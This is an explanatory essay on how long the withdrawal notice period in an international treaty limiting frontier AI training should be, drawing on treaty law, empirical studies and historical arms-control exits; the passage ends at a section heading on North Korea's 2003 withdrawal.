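# How long the withdrawal notice period in an AI treaty should be

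## What a withdrawal notice period is

A withdrawal notice period is the time between a state's formal announcement that it is leaving a treaty and the date its exit takes effect. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer found in *Terminating Treaties* (2012) that the most common exit clauses require twelve or six months' notice. In treaties, "withdrawal" and "denunciation" both mean leaving. When one state leaves a treaty with many parties, the treaty normally continues for the rest, but a treaty between two states ends when either leaves.

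The right length of the notice period is unsettled for any treaty that would limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A state that left such a treaty could resume building the systems it had given up, possibly quite soon, and the other parties would have to use the notice period to prepare.

### What an AI treaty might limit

The usual example is a compute limit, a ceiling on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a model, and developers measure the computation it takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty built around a compute limit. It comes from the Machine Intelligence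 Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The paper puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the ceiling. AI could still improve under a compute limit, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). For that reason, the draft treaty would also restrict some research and forbid anyone to keep more than a small cluster of AI chips outside monitored facilities.

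No treaty of this kind is in force as of early December 2026. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an understanding does not cap AI training. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue on AI, which *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says are meant to assess evidence and build agreement.

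A binding AI treaty has been signed but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counts 21 signatories to its Framework Convention on AI, which aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention would not cap the size of a model. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch government's treaty database lists one, by the European Union in May 2026.

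### One withdrawal, step by step

Suppose a treaty with a compute limit is in force among many parties, and its exit clause requires six months' notice. One party, Ruritania, wants to leave.

On 10 January the state's government decides to withdraw. This decision changes nothing under the treaty. National law determines who may make it. In the United States, for example, the conventional view is that the president may carry out a lawful withdrawal without Congress's approval, though *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) cites commentary that calls the point highly controversial.

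On 1 March Ruritania delivers a written notice to the depositary, the government or organization that keeps the treaty's official papers. Under the general law of treaties, a notice counts as made when the depositary receives it, whatever the date on the letter, but each of the other parties counts as having received it only once the depositary has informed that party. A slow depositary could therefore leave the other parties with less than the full six months' notice, unless the treaty sets a different starting point.

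The notice period runs from 1 March to 1 September. Ruritania is still a full party throughout, and its obligations continue "unabated", in Helfer's word. If it trains a model above the limit in August, it breaks the treaty, and it stays responsible for the breach after it has left. It may still do whatever the treaty does not forbid, which could include building data centres. The other parties also remain bound, so they may not exceed the limit in August even if they expect Ruritania to exceed it in September.

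Ruritania's withdrawal takes legal effect on 1 September, the effective date, and its future obligations end. A training run that would have been a breach on 31 August is now lawful. The other parties could have responded to a breach with whatever sanctions the treaty provides. They could also have used the general law on serious breaches, which lets any party suspend a treaty for itself if one party's violation radically changes the position of all. A breach of a limit on a technological race fits that description well. They have neither remedy against a lawful exit, as Helfer explains, although they can still withhold the benefits of membership or apply pressure outside the treaty. They also remain bound to one another. A rival that waits until 1 September to give its own notice is held to the limit until the following March, unless all the parties agree to release it sooner.

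### The default rules of the Vienna Convention

Negotiators may write almost any withdrawal rule. If they leave a gap, the general rules in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, apply. Five of its articles are relevant to notice.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (British foreign ministry text, FCDO 1980) lets a state withdraw from a treaty in two ways. It can follow the treaty's own provisions, or it can leave at any time with the consent of all the parties, after consultation with the other contracting states. A withdrawal that meets neither condition has no effect, so a state that then stops performing its obligations is still a party and may be in breach. Unanimous consent can also shorten a notice period that has already begun.

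Article 56 covers treaties with no clause on termination or exit. The presumption is that no party may leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that leaves on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. Many treaties lack an exit clause. Helfer cites a sample of 142 agreements in which 60 per cent had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not.

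Nobody has settled which treaties without an exit clause imply a right to leave. Humphrey Waldock, who drafted rules on this for the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, listed alliances and trade treaties among those a state could quit, and disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. The commission disagreed over his lists, and Article 56 is the compromise. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The committee that oversees the covenant replied that the omission was deliberate and that no party could withdraw, and North Korea later resumed reporting to it. Other states have ignored Article 56's twelve-month notice period. The United States gave no notice period when it left a protocol on consular disputes, apparently intending to leave immediately. An AI treaty without an exit clause could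 face the same dispute over whether states may leave, since a compute limit looks more like disarmament than trade, and its drafters could not count on a year's notice by default.

Article 65 sets a three-month period for objections, which is easy to mistake for a notice period. It belongs to a separate procedure for a state that relies on a ground in the Convention itself, such as fraud, another party's serious breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. That state must tell the other parties what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. It may go ahead if nobody objects. Otherwise the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, any of them may start a conciliation procedure. Finke suggests that a fundamental change of circumstances might arise under an AI agreement if a state outside it gained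 a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. However, Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators of an AI treaty would almost certainly have discussed outsiders catching up.

Under Article 68, a state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. Ruritania could revoke its letter on 31 August, and the FCDO text does not require anyone's agreement. Helfer compiled the best-known count of treaty exits, which lists 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. The count leaves out notices that states revoked in time, so states gave more notices than that.

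Under Article 70, a state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect. Withdrawal does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose while the state was a party. The parties can agree to different terms.

These rules bind a state that has not joined the Vienna Convention only if they are also customary law, which Helfer treats as an open question. An express withdrawal clause in the treaty avoids the problem.

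### Devices that resemble a notice period

An initial lock-in is a period after a treaty enters into force during which no state may give notice of withdrawal. The notice period can start only after the lock-in ends, so with a two-year lock-in and six months' notice, the earliest a state can leave is two and a half years after the treaty enters into force. A lock-in protects a treaty only in its early years, whereas the notice period applies whenever a state withdraws.

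A fixed term ends the treaty for all parties on a date they know from the start. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years. No party has to announce the end of a fixed term, and all of them can prepare for it. Finke warns that AI developers who expect no renewal could use the last months of the term to get ready to expand.

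States that suspend a treaty between themselves remain parties to it but need not perform it during the suspension, and they must not obstruct its resumption. A withdrawing state, by contrast, must keep performing the treaty throughout its notice period.

Some obligations continue after a state withdraws. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends, and a state that leaves the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must still meet the financial and contractual obligations it built up as a party. Drafters can also make the date a withdrawal takes effect depend on an event. Under the Geneva Conventions, a withdrawal announced during an armed conflict takes effect only after peace has been concluded and the people they protect have been released and sent home.

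### The supreme-interests clause

Most exit clauses let a state leave without giving a reason. Arms control treaties usually require one, under a standard provision called the supreme-interests clause. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests", and its notice had to describe those events. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause.

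The word "decides" is important because it leaves every part of the test to the withdrawing state, as the lawyer Abram Chayes, whom Helfer quotes, observed in 1972. That state judges whether the events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty, and whether they threaten its supreme interests. Other governments may call the explanation a pretext, and they have sometimes disputed whether an exit was valid, but the clause gives them no veto. The state must explain itself in public, which does it some political damage, but the remaining legal restraint is the notice period. Finke recommends that an AI agreement allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, so an AI treaty may well adopt this clause and depend on the notice period in the same way.

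### What notice is for

A state that withdraws from a treaty, unlike one that cheats and tries to hide it, has to tell its partners beforehand. This warning gives them time to adjust their own plans.

The notice period also gives the departing state time to reconsider. Because the notice can be revoked, a government can change its mind, or a new government can reverse its predecessor's decision, without reapplying for membership.

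States can also bargain during the notice period. Helfer describes leaving, or threatening to leave, as a way for a state to gain influence over a treaty or an organization. The United States used this tactic against the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, and rejoined both after pressing them to change. A pending withdrawal sets a deadline for talks, which may help settle a real grievance or may simply reward the state for threatening to leave.

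Lastly, notice protects the other parties against sudden opportunism. Without it, a state could enjoy a treaty's benefits until it was ready to do something the treaty forbids, then withdraw and lawfully do it the same day. Because obligations continue during the notice period, notice discourages withdrawals in which a state, as Helfer puts it, "seeks to exit and then immediately violate a rule" it had accepted. A state that can spend six months preparing for the forbidden act loses much less by waiting than one that cannot prepare, so notice deters it less.

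Exit clauses also help to bring states in, so the longest notice period that negotiators can get is not necessarily the best. Governments are readier to join a treaty, and to accept deeper commitments, when they can leave if it turns out badly. Helfer argues that if leaving is too hard, the parties may never reach agreement, or they may break the treaty when compliance becomes more burdensome. For a compute limit, a secret breach could be worse than an open exit because the other parties would get no warning of the training run.

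It is less clear that governments have weighed all this when choosing the length of a notice period. Richard Bilder's *Managing the Risks of International Agreement* (1981), an early study of treaty clauses as tools for handling risk, warned that states sometimes include such clauses out of habit, and that final clauses had largely become boilerplate. Helfer found too much variety among exit clauses for habit to explain it all, and concluded that governments do fit them to the subject. The disagreement affects how far older treaties can guide a new one, because a notice period that negotiators copied from an earlier treaty is poor evidence of how much time anyone needed.

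## How long existing treaties make a state wait

Notice periods in major treaties run from three months to two years, and most of the arms control treaties are at the short end. The table compares thirteen exit clauses.

| Treaty | Exit article | Notice period | Grounds required | Who receives the notice | Initial lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | IV | 3 months | Supreme-interests clause, no statement of events | All other parties | None |
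| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (1968) | X | 3 months | Supreme-interests clause, with a statement of events | All other parties and the UN Security Council | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | XIII | 3 months | Supreme-interests clause, with a statement | All other parties and the UN Security Council | None |
| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons (2010) | XIV | 3 months | Supreme-interests clause, with a statement | The other party | None |
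| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | XV | 6 months | Supreme-interests clause, with a statement | The other party | None |
| INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | XV | 6 months | Supreme-interests clause, with a statement | The other party | None |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | XVII | 6 months | Supreme-interests clause, with a statement | The other party | None |
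| North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO (1949) | 13 | 12 months | None | The US government, as depositary | 20 years, ended in 1969 |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) | 127 | 12 months | None | The UN Secretary-General, as depositary | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or nuclear ban treaty (2017) | 17 | 12 months, longer during an armed conflict | Supreme-interests clause, with a statement | The UN Secretary-General, as depositary | None |
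| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 28 | 12 months | None | The UN Secretary-General, as depositary | 3 years, counted separately for each party |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | XXIII | 2 years | None | The US government | None, but no exit before the end of 1936 |
| Treaty on European Union (exit article in force since 2009) | 50 | 2 years by default | None | The European Council | None |

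The ABM, INF, START I, New START and Washington treaties have all ended, but they still matter as precedents because each limited a military technology in which the parties competed. Finke calls START I perhaps the closest existing agreement to an AI treaty. Finke's survey contains two errors. It lists a six-month notice period for the NPT, but Article X sets three months. It also describes a withdrawal from the nuclear ban treaty during an armed conflict as invalid, but Article 17 only postpones the withdrawal until the conflict ends.

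Eight of the thirteen treaties contain the supreme-interests clause, and all eight deal with weapons. A treaty can include this clause and still require a long wait. The nuclear ban treaty, for example, kept the NPT's grounds for leaving but raised the notice period from three months to twelve. But no state with nuclear weapons has signed the ban, so the states that accepted the longer wait had no arsenals to rebuild and probably gave up little by agreeing to it.

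The treaties also differ in when the notice period starts. Under New START, the three months ran from the day the other party received the notice. Under the Rome Statute, the nuclear ban treaty and the Paris Agreement, the twelve months run from the day the depositary receives it. The NPT and the test ban treaty instead require the departing state to notify every other party itself, three months before it leaves. A few days' delay in delivery makes little difference to a twelve-month wait but could use up a noticeable part of a three-month one.

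### Article 50 and the Paris Agreement

Two well-known figures, the European Union's two years and the Paris Agreement's four, are easy to misread.

A member state that wants to leave the European Union notifies the European Council and then negotiates a withdrawal agreement. EU law stops applying to the state when that agreement enters into force or, if there is no agreement, two years after the notification. The European Council can extend this two-year period, but only by unanimous decision and with the departing state's consent.

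The two years are therefore a default deadline for a negotiation. If a withdrawal agreement entered into force after nine months, the state's membership would end then. Extensions can also make the wait longer. The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, about 34 months later.

A departing state cannot shorten the two years by itself, and the other members cannot extend them without its consent. They can, however, let it leave early by approving a withdrawal agreement, which requires a qualified majority of the governments and the consent of the European Parliament. A member that wanted the full two years to prepare could therefore be outvoted. In an AI treaty, a clause of this type would give a minority of members that wanted more time less protection than the two-year figure suggests.

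The Paris Agreement's four years are the sum of two different periods. A party may give notice only once three years have passed since the agreement entered into force for it, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the depositary receives the notice. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016. For the original parties, the arithmetic was:

- earliest notice: 4 November 2016 + 3 years = 4 November 2019
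- earliest exit: 4 November 2019 + 1 year = 4 November 2020

The Paris Agreement bars a party from giving notice only during its first three years of membership. A government that gives notice in its tenth year therefore waits one year. The United States rejoined in February 2021, so its new three-year period had ended when it gave its second notice in January 2025, and it also had to wait only a year. NATO's twenty-year lock-in and one-year notice period add up to twenty-one years, but the lock-in expired in 1969 and members now wait only one year.

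Even in the early years, some states could have avoided the Paris Agreement's lock-in by leaving its parent treaty, the UN climate convention of 1992. Article 28 of the Paris Agreement treats a state that leaves the convention as having left the agreement too, as Helfer (2019) notes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. The convention has its own three-year lock-in and one-year notice period, but it entered into force in March 1994, so the lock-in ended in 1997 for its early members. One of those states could have been out of both treaties within a year of the Paris Agreement's first day, but it would have had to leave the whole UN climate system. If an AI treaty were a protocol to a broader convention, its drafters would have to check both exit clauses.

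### Longer notice where states are tempted to defect

In *Exit, No Exit*, the political scientists Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined 86 agreements and offered the leading explanation of why notice periods differ. Their explanation starts from the kind of problem a treaty is supposed to solve.

In an enforcement problem, each party would gain by breaking the rules while the others kept them. Pollution control is a standard case, since a country that keeps polluting still enjoys the cleaner air from its neighbours' cuts. In a commitment problem, a government doubts that it or its successors will stick to a policy it now favours. For instance, a government that wants foreign investment may promise not to seize factories, knowing that a later government might be tempted to seize them.

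A notice period suits an enforcement problem because it guards against sudden opportunism. A lock-in is more useful for a commitment problem, where a government worries about its own future resolve, because it rules out withdrawal while the new policy becomes established. According to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Koremenos and Nau found that treaties addressing an enforcement problem were more likely to have longer notice periods, and that treaties addressing a commitment problem were more likely to have longer lock-ins.

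Helfer reports that a later and larger study by Koremenos found the same pattern. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent of the agreements in that sample. It found escape clauses, which let a state temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement, in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or fixed term. Koremenos argues that details such as the notice period discourage states from using this flexibility opportunistically.

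The share of treaties with an exit clause varies a good deal between samples. It was 60 per cent in the random sample from which Koremenos and Nau apparently took their 86 agreements. An older survey, which Helfer also cites, found such clauses in nearly 90 per cent of treaties registered with the United Nations between 1967 and 1971. A drafter can safely conclude little more than that exit clauses are normal.

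A compute limit creates an acute enforcement problem, because a state that trained a larger model while its rivals held back could gain a lasting advantage. On Koremenos and Nau's theory, such a treaty should therefore have a notice period towards the long end of the range. Their result does not give a number of months, though, and most of the treaties in their random sample have only two parties. It also compares the terms that negotiators wrote, which does not show that longer notice made states behave better.

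Arms control is an awkward case for the theory. The temptation to defect is strong and the consequences can be grave, yet the notice periods are short. Finke places a four-month period at the 28th percentile of Koremenos and Nau's agreements, so at least seven in ten of them require more notice than the NPT does. Treaties between Washington and Moscow also fit the theory poorly. START I set a six-month period in 1991, and the Moscow Treaty set three months in 2002. New START also set three months in 2010, though it covered the same kind of weapons as START I and gave the same grounds for leaving. The temptation to cheat is unlikely to have halved between START I and New START. Negotiators may simply have worked from the most recent text.

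### How the NPT got its three months

The NPT's negotiators copied almost all the wording of the withdrawal article in the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) compare the two articles in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*. The test ban treaty's Article IV, in the text published by the FCDO (1964), combines the supreme-interests clause with three months' notice to all other parties. The NPT also requires the departing state to notify the Security Council and describe the events it believes have jeopardized its supreme interests.

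Delegations argued about nearly every other part of the clause. The Soviet Union doubted that the treaty needed a withdrawal clause, since in its view sovereignty already allowed any state to leave any treaty, and a written clause might suggest otherwise. The United States insisted on one, saying that the Senate would not approve the treaty without it, although Nielsen and Simpson find it unclear why the Senate would have refused. Italy and West Germany did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for ever, because NATO might one day dissolve and leave them without protection.

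States also disagreed about the grounds for leaving. Egypt wanted withdrawal to depend on specific events, such as another party's violation or a transfer of nuclear weapons by an outside state, rather than on the departing state's discretion. Brazil and Nigeria wanted broader grounds. Brazil's amendment would have covered circumstances that had not yet arisen, and Nigeria wanted a state to be able to leave if other countries' refusal to join threatened the balance of power in its region. Canada objected that Nigeria's wording could delay ratification, because governments would wait to see who else joined.

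Brazil and Romania also objected to the procedure. Brazil thought it enough to notify the three depositary governments, and opposed notifying the Security Council because some of its members might not be parties to the treaty. Romania wanted to delete the statement of events because it considered the contents the departing government's own business.

Nielsen and Simpson report no notable objection to the length of the notice period, relying on Mohammed Shaker's history of the negotiations, which they describe as the most exhaustive analysis of the clause. The lack of objections could mean that the delegations thought three months was about right. But the history gives no sign that anyone worked out how long the other parties would need to respond to a withdrawal. The delegations fought over who should receive the withdrawal notice, so they would presumably have fought over its timing too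 if they had thought it important.

The situations negotiators had in mind help explain why a short notice period seemed acceptable. During the test ban talks, they discussed three reasons for leaving: another party's failure to meet its obligations, a nuclear explosion by a state outside the treaty, and an explosion that nobody could attribute. China, which had not joined and was working on a bomb, was the obvious outside state. In each case the departing state would be reacting to someone else's conduct, so a long wait would hold back a state that had kept its promises while its rival went on testing.

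Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the test ban's negotiators gave little thought to a member that left without such provocation. This omission is serious for a treaty on frontier AI, because a party might leave to get ahead just as easily as it might leave because an outsider was catching up. The three-month notice period is a compromise that suits a state responding to an outsider, and it was not designed to protect the remaining parties from a member seeking an advantage over them.

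Other treaties had different practical problems. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the battleships of five powers, required two years' notice. Battleships took years to build, so a government could not quickly transform its fleet once the notice period ended. A state that leaves an organization has to settle budgets, staff and unfinished business. That is probably one reason why NATO and the International Criminal Court require a year's notice and why, as Helfer notes, the International Labour Organization requires two. A year is also the Vienna Convention's default, which makes it an easy choice for negotiators without strong views.

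### Whether longer notice puts states off signing

Even if longer notice offers more protection, states may refuse to accept it. The best available test of this comes from environmental treaties. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) recorded the notice period in 619 agreements, each with at least three parties.

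| Notice period | Share of the 619 agreements |
|---|---|
| Less than 12 months | Just over a quarter |
| Exactly 12 months | About 34% |
| More than 12 months | About 2% |
| None stated | About 36% |

The rarity of long notice periods is surprising. Environmental agreements pose a textbook enforcement problem, so Koremenos and Nau's theory predicts that many of them would require more than the usual year's notice. Agreements that state no period do not necessarily allow immediate exit, since the Vienna Convention's default rules may apply.

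Peacock and colleagues then asked which agreements states chose to sign. They built a network linking each state to the agreements it had signed. Their main model started from the network in 2004 and estimated what best accounted for the roughly 1,200 signatures added by 2014. Popular agreements attract more members, and states tend to join agreements that others in their region have joined, so the model allows for influence between signatures instead of treating each as a separate decision, as an ordinary regression would. It also accounts for each agreement's subject and strictness, and for each state's power and political system.

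States were more likely to sign agreements with longer notice periods. The odds that an agreement with more than twelve months' notice would gain another signatory were over ten times those of an agreement with exactly twelve, and 7.6 times in a second version of the model. For agreements with less than twelve months' notice, the odds were about a sixth of the twelve-month figure. Peacock and colleagues had expected longer notice to encourage signing, because members then know that the others cannot suddenly quit and leave them to carry the burden.

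The data are too thin to support a factor of ten with much confidence. Only about a dozen of the 619 agreements, or two per cent, have long notice periods, and a few popular ones could produce most of the effect. When Peacock and colleagues looked at ratifications, which bind a state, instead of signatures, the factor fell to about 2.8. When they ran the model on only the years 1994 to 2004, agreements with more than twelve months' notice were significantly less likely to attract signatures. They infer that the effect changed over time, but with so few long-notice agreements, there may be no stable effect to measure.

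Peacock and colleagues found stronger support for familiarity. A state that had signed four earlier agreements with a given notice period had about twice the odds of signing another as a state that had signed only one. They suggest that the same officials advise on treaty after treaty, come to like the clauses they know, and confirm their own past advice by approving them again. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had the three-year lock-in and one-year notice period that negotiators later wrote into the Paris Agreement. These findings give some support to Bilder's suspicion that final clauses owe much to habit. They also suggest that legal advisers would resist an AI treaty less if its notice period were conventional, such as six or twelve months.

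The result on longer notice may well not hold for a security treaty. Peacock and colleagues assume that a 24-month period burdens a state little more than a 12-month one, which is plausible for many environmental agreements. Under a compute limit, the second year could be very burdensome. A state might have to stay under the limit while an outsider built a more capable system, and its government would foresee this when deciding whether to sign. Peacock and colleagues themselves expect officials to rely less on habit and deliberate more carefully when the stakes are high.

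The study also counts every signature equally. A fisheries or pollution agreement often benefits from each additional member, but a treaty on frontier AI depends on the few states that have the chips and the laboratories. A notice period that attracted sixty governments but repelled the United States or China would fail, even though it would look like a success in this kind of model. Enforcement also complicates the comparison, because a compute limit would probably need penalties, and agreements that allowed sanctions or the revocation of the treaty for non-compliance had about a seventh of the odds of attracting a signature. The dataset includes a category for weapons, but Peacock and colleagues did not estimate the effect of notice within it.

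Great powers have accepted a long wait to leave a treaty on a central weapon at least once. In the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to two years' notice, with no exit before the end of 1936. If one power gave notice, the treaty would end for all five on the same date, so none had to fear staying under the limits while a rival that had left was free to build. Under the NPT and the nuclear ban treaty, the remaining parties are still bound after one withdraws.

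## Arms-control exits and what states did before they took effect

A state leaving an arms-control treaty can use the notice period to prepare for what the treaty bans, then do it soon after the withdrawal takes effect. The United States began building missile-interceptor silos two days after it left the ABM Treaty, and 16 days after it left the INF Treaty it tested a missile that treaty had banned. Japan and North Korea took longer to act after leaving their treaties.

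| Exit | Notice | Effective date | First major act the treaty had banned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 | Laying down the battleship *Yamato*, 4 November 1937 | 10 months |
| United States, ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Building interceptor silos in Alaska, 15 June 2002 | 2 days |
| North Korea, NPT | 12 March 1993, halted on 11 June 1993, revived on 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003 (disputed) | Nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 3 years 9 months |
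| United States, INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Flight test of a ground-launched cruise missile, 18 August 2019 | 16 days |

The length of the notice period does not explain these gaps. The longest gap followed North Korea's single day of notice in 2003. The two American gaps were short because the United States had little work left to do before the first banned act when each withdrawal took effect.

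### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington treaty held Japan's battleship fleet to three-fifths of the British or American tonnage, which Japanese naval leaders resented. It also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The 1930 London treaty stopped Britain, the United States and Japan from starting new battleships until the end of 1936, but neither treaty restricted design work.

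Japan's naval staff asked for plans for a much larger ship in October 1934, about two months before the government gave notice. The designers finished a first version in March 1935 and went through more than twenty others. The navy chose one in July 1936, but changes to the engines continued until March 1937. The ship, the *Yamato*, displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18-inch guns. A shipyard at Kure laid it down ten months after the treaty ended, and the navy commissioned it in December 1941.

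Japan also did some building during the two-year notice period. In July 1936 it laid down the aircraft carrier *Hiryū* and enlarged the ship's design, because the limits on carrier tonnage would lapse before it was complete.

The other powers also used the notice period. They met Japan at a conference in London in December 1935, but Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States and walked out in January. In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty without it. The treaty limited new battleships to 14-inch guns, but allowed 16-inch guns if any of the Washington powers didn't join, and larger ships if a country outside the treaty built them. Britain ordered two battleships that July and laid both down on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could.

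Two years' notice gave the other parties time to agree on a replacement and to start building before Japan did, though it did not change Japan's mind. They could start on the first day after the treaty ended because Japan's notice had ended it for them too.

But the three governments could not tell from the notice what Japan was planning to build. Japan kept the *Yamato*'s size secret, and when they asked in February 1938 whether it was building ships above 35,000 tons, it refused to say. That June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons, still well below the size of the *Yamato*, which was already under construction at Kure.

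### The United States and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty allowed each side one site for defending against long-range missiles, plus agreed test ranges. The American site was in North Dakota. President George W. Bush's administration wanted to put interceptors at Fort Greely in Alaska, which the treaty did not permit.

The United States began preparing before it gave notice that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Contractors started clearing trees at Fort Greely in late August 2001, which the Pentagon treated as lawful because nobody was yet building a missile-defence system. But in October the administration postponed tests in which a ship's radar would have tracked a long-range missile, because they might have broken the treaty.

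Bush announced the United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001, and it took effect on 13 June 2002. Construction of six interceptor silos began two days later, on 15 June. In October a ship's radar tracked the target in an interception test, the kind of experiment the Pentagon had put off a year earlier. The first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004.

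Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, conclude that the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was lawful, although they take a strict view of withdrawal from the NPT. Bunn served on the American delegation that negotiated the NPT, and Rhinelander was legal adviser to the delegation that negotiated the ABM Treaty. They point out that the ABM Treaty gave the UN Security Council no role and left disputes to a two-party commission that met in secret.

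Russia called the decision a mistake but did not try to prevent it. On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the effective date, Bush and President Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited deployed strategic warheads. On 14 June Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an earlier nuclear treaty that had never entered into force. The six-month notice period therefore helped both governments manage the break, though they had begun discussing warhead cuts before the United States gave notice.

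It was also an easy case, because a few interceptors could not have stopped Russia's arsenal. Two years passed between the first construction work and the first interceptor, so Russia had much longer than six months to respond to anything that could affect its security. A notice period is tested far less when the first banned act only begins a long project.

### The United States and the INF Treaty

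The INF Treaty barred its parties from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The parties could still do research and design work, and they could keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

Both permissions helped the United States. Since 2014 it had accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In late 2017 Congress authorized money for research on an American equivalent, and the Pentagon said the work would stay within the treaty. The United States eventually tested a version of the Tomahawk, a missile its navy had used for decades, and fired it from a type of launcher that American warships carry.

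President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In December his administration gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 it gave formal notice of withdrawal and suspended its own obligations, citing Russia's breach. Russia suspended its obligations in turn. The notice period still ran for six months, but by then neither government accepted the treaty's limits.

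In March the Pentagon said it was starting to make components for ground-launched missiles, work it would have considered inconsistent with the treaty before the suspension. Officials told reporters they planned to test a cruise missile in August. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and on the 18th the missile flew more than 500 kilometres in a test at San Nicolas Island, off California. In December the United States tested a ballistic missile with a range that the treaty had banned.

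The wait achieved little. The United States had offered to stay if Russia destroyed its missiles, but Russia continued to deny that they violated the treaty. The United States held off on a flight test until its exit was complete, so the effective date still constrained it somewhat even after the suspension. But a state that accuses its partner of a serious breach can try to escape its obligations on the first day of a notice period, and if it succeeds, the length of the period hardly matters.

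### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and it did so twice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that NPT members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 1992 its inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had reported. North Korea refused their request to visit more sites. The agency's board backed the inspectors, and on 12 March 1993 North Korea gave its first notice of withdrawal.

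Bunn and Rhinelander write that the three months' notice was meant to give Security Council members time to consult, find out more about the causes and consequences of the withdrawal, and negotiate a response. Finding out more was difficult from the start because North Korea did not offer to admit inspectors during the notice period (Bunn and Timerbaev, *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, 2005).

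The IAEA referred the case to the Council at the beginning of April. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, a majority of the Council seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but China, which has a veto, was opposed. On 11 May, two months into the three-month notice period, the Council passed a resolution that only called on North Korea to let the inspectors in and reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea ignored the request.

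Direct talks worked better. American and North Korean officials met in New York on 2 June 1993. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea halted it in return for assurances that included a promise not to threaten or use force. The halt probably came about because the approaching date pushed both governments into talks. Bunn and his co-authors link it to former president Jimmy Carter's meeting with Kim Il Sung, but Carter did not go to Pyongyang until June 1994, during a second crisis, in which the United States considered attacking North Korea's nuclear sites. His visit prepared the way for the Agreed Framework of October 1994, which froze the plutonium programme for most of a decade.

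The freeze collapsed after October 2002, when American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

#### Whether one day was enough

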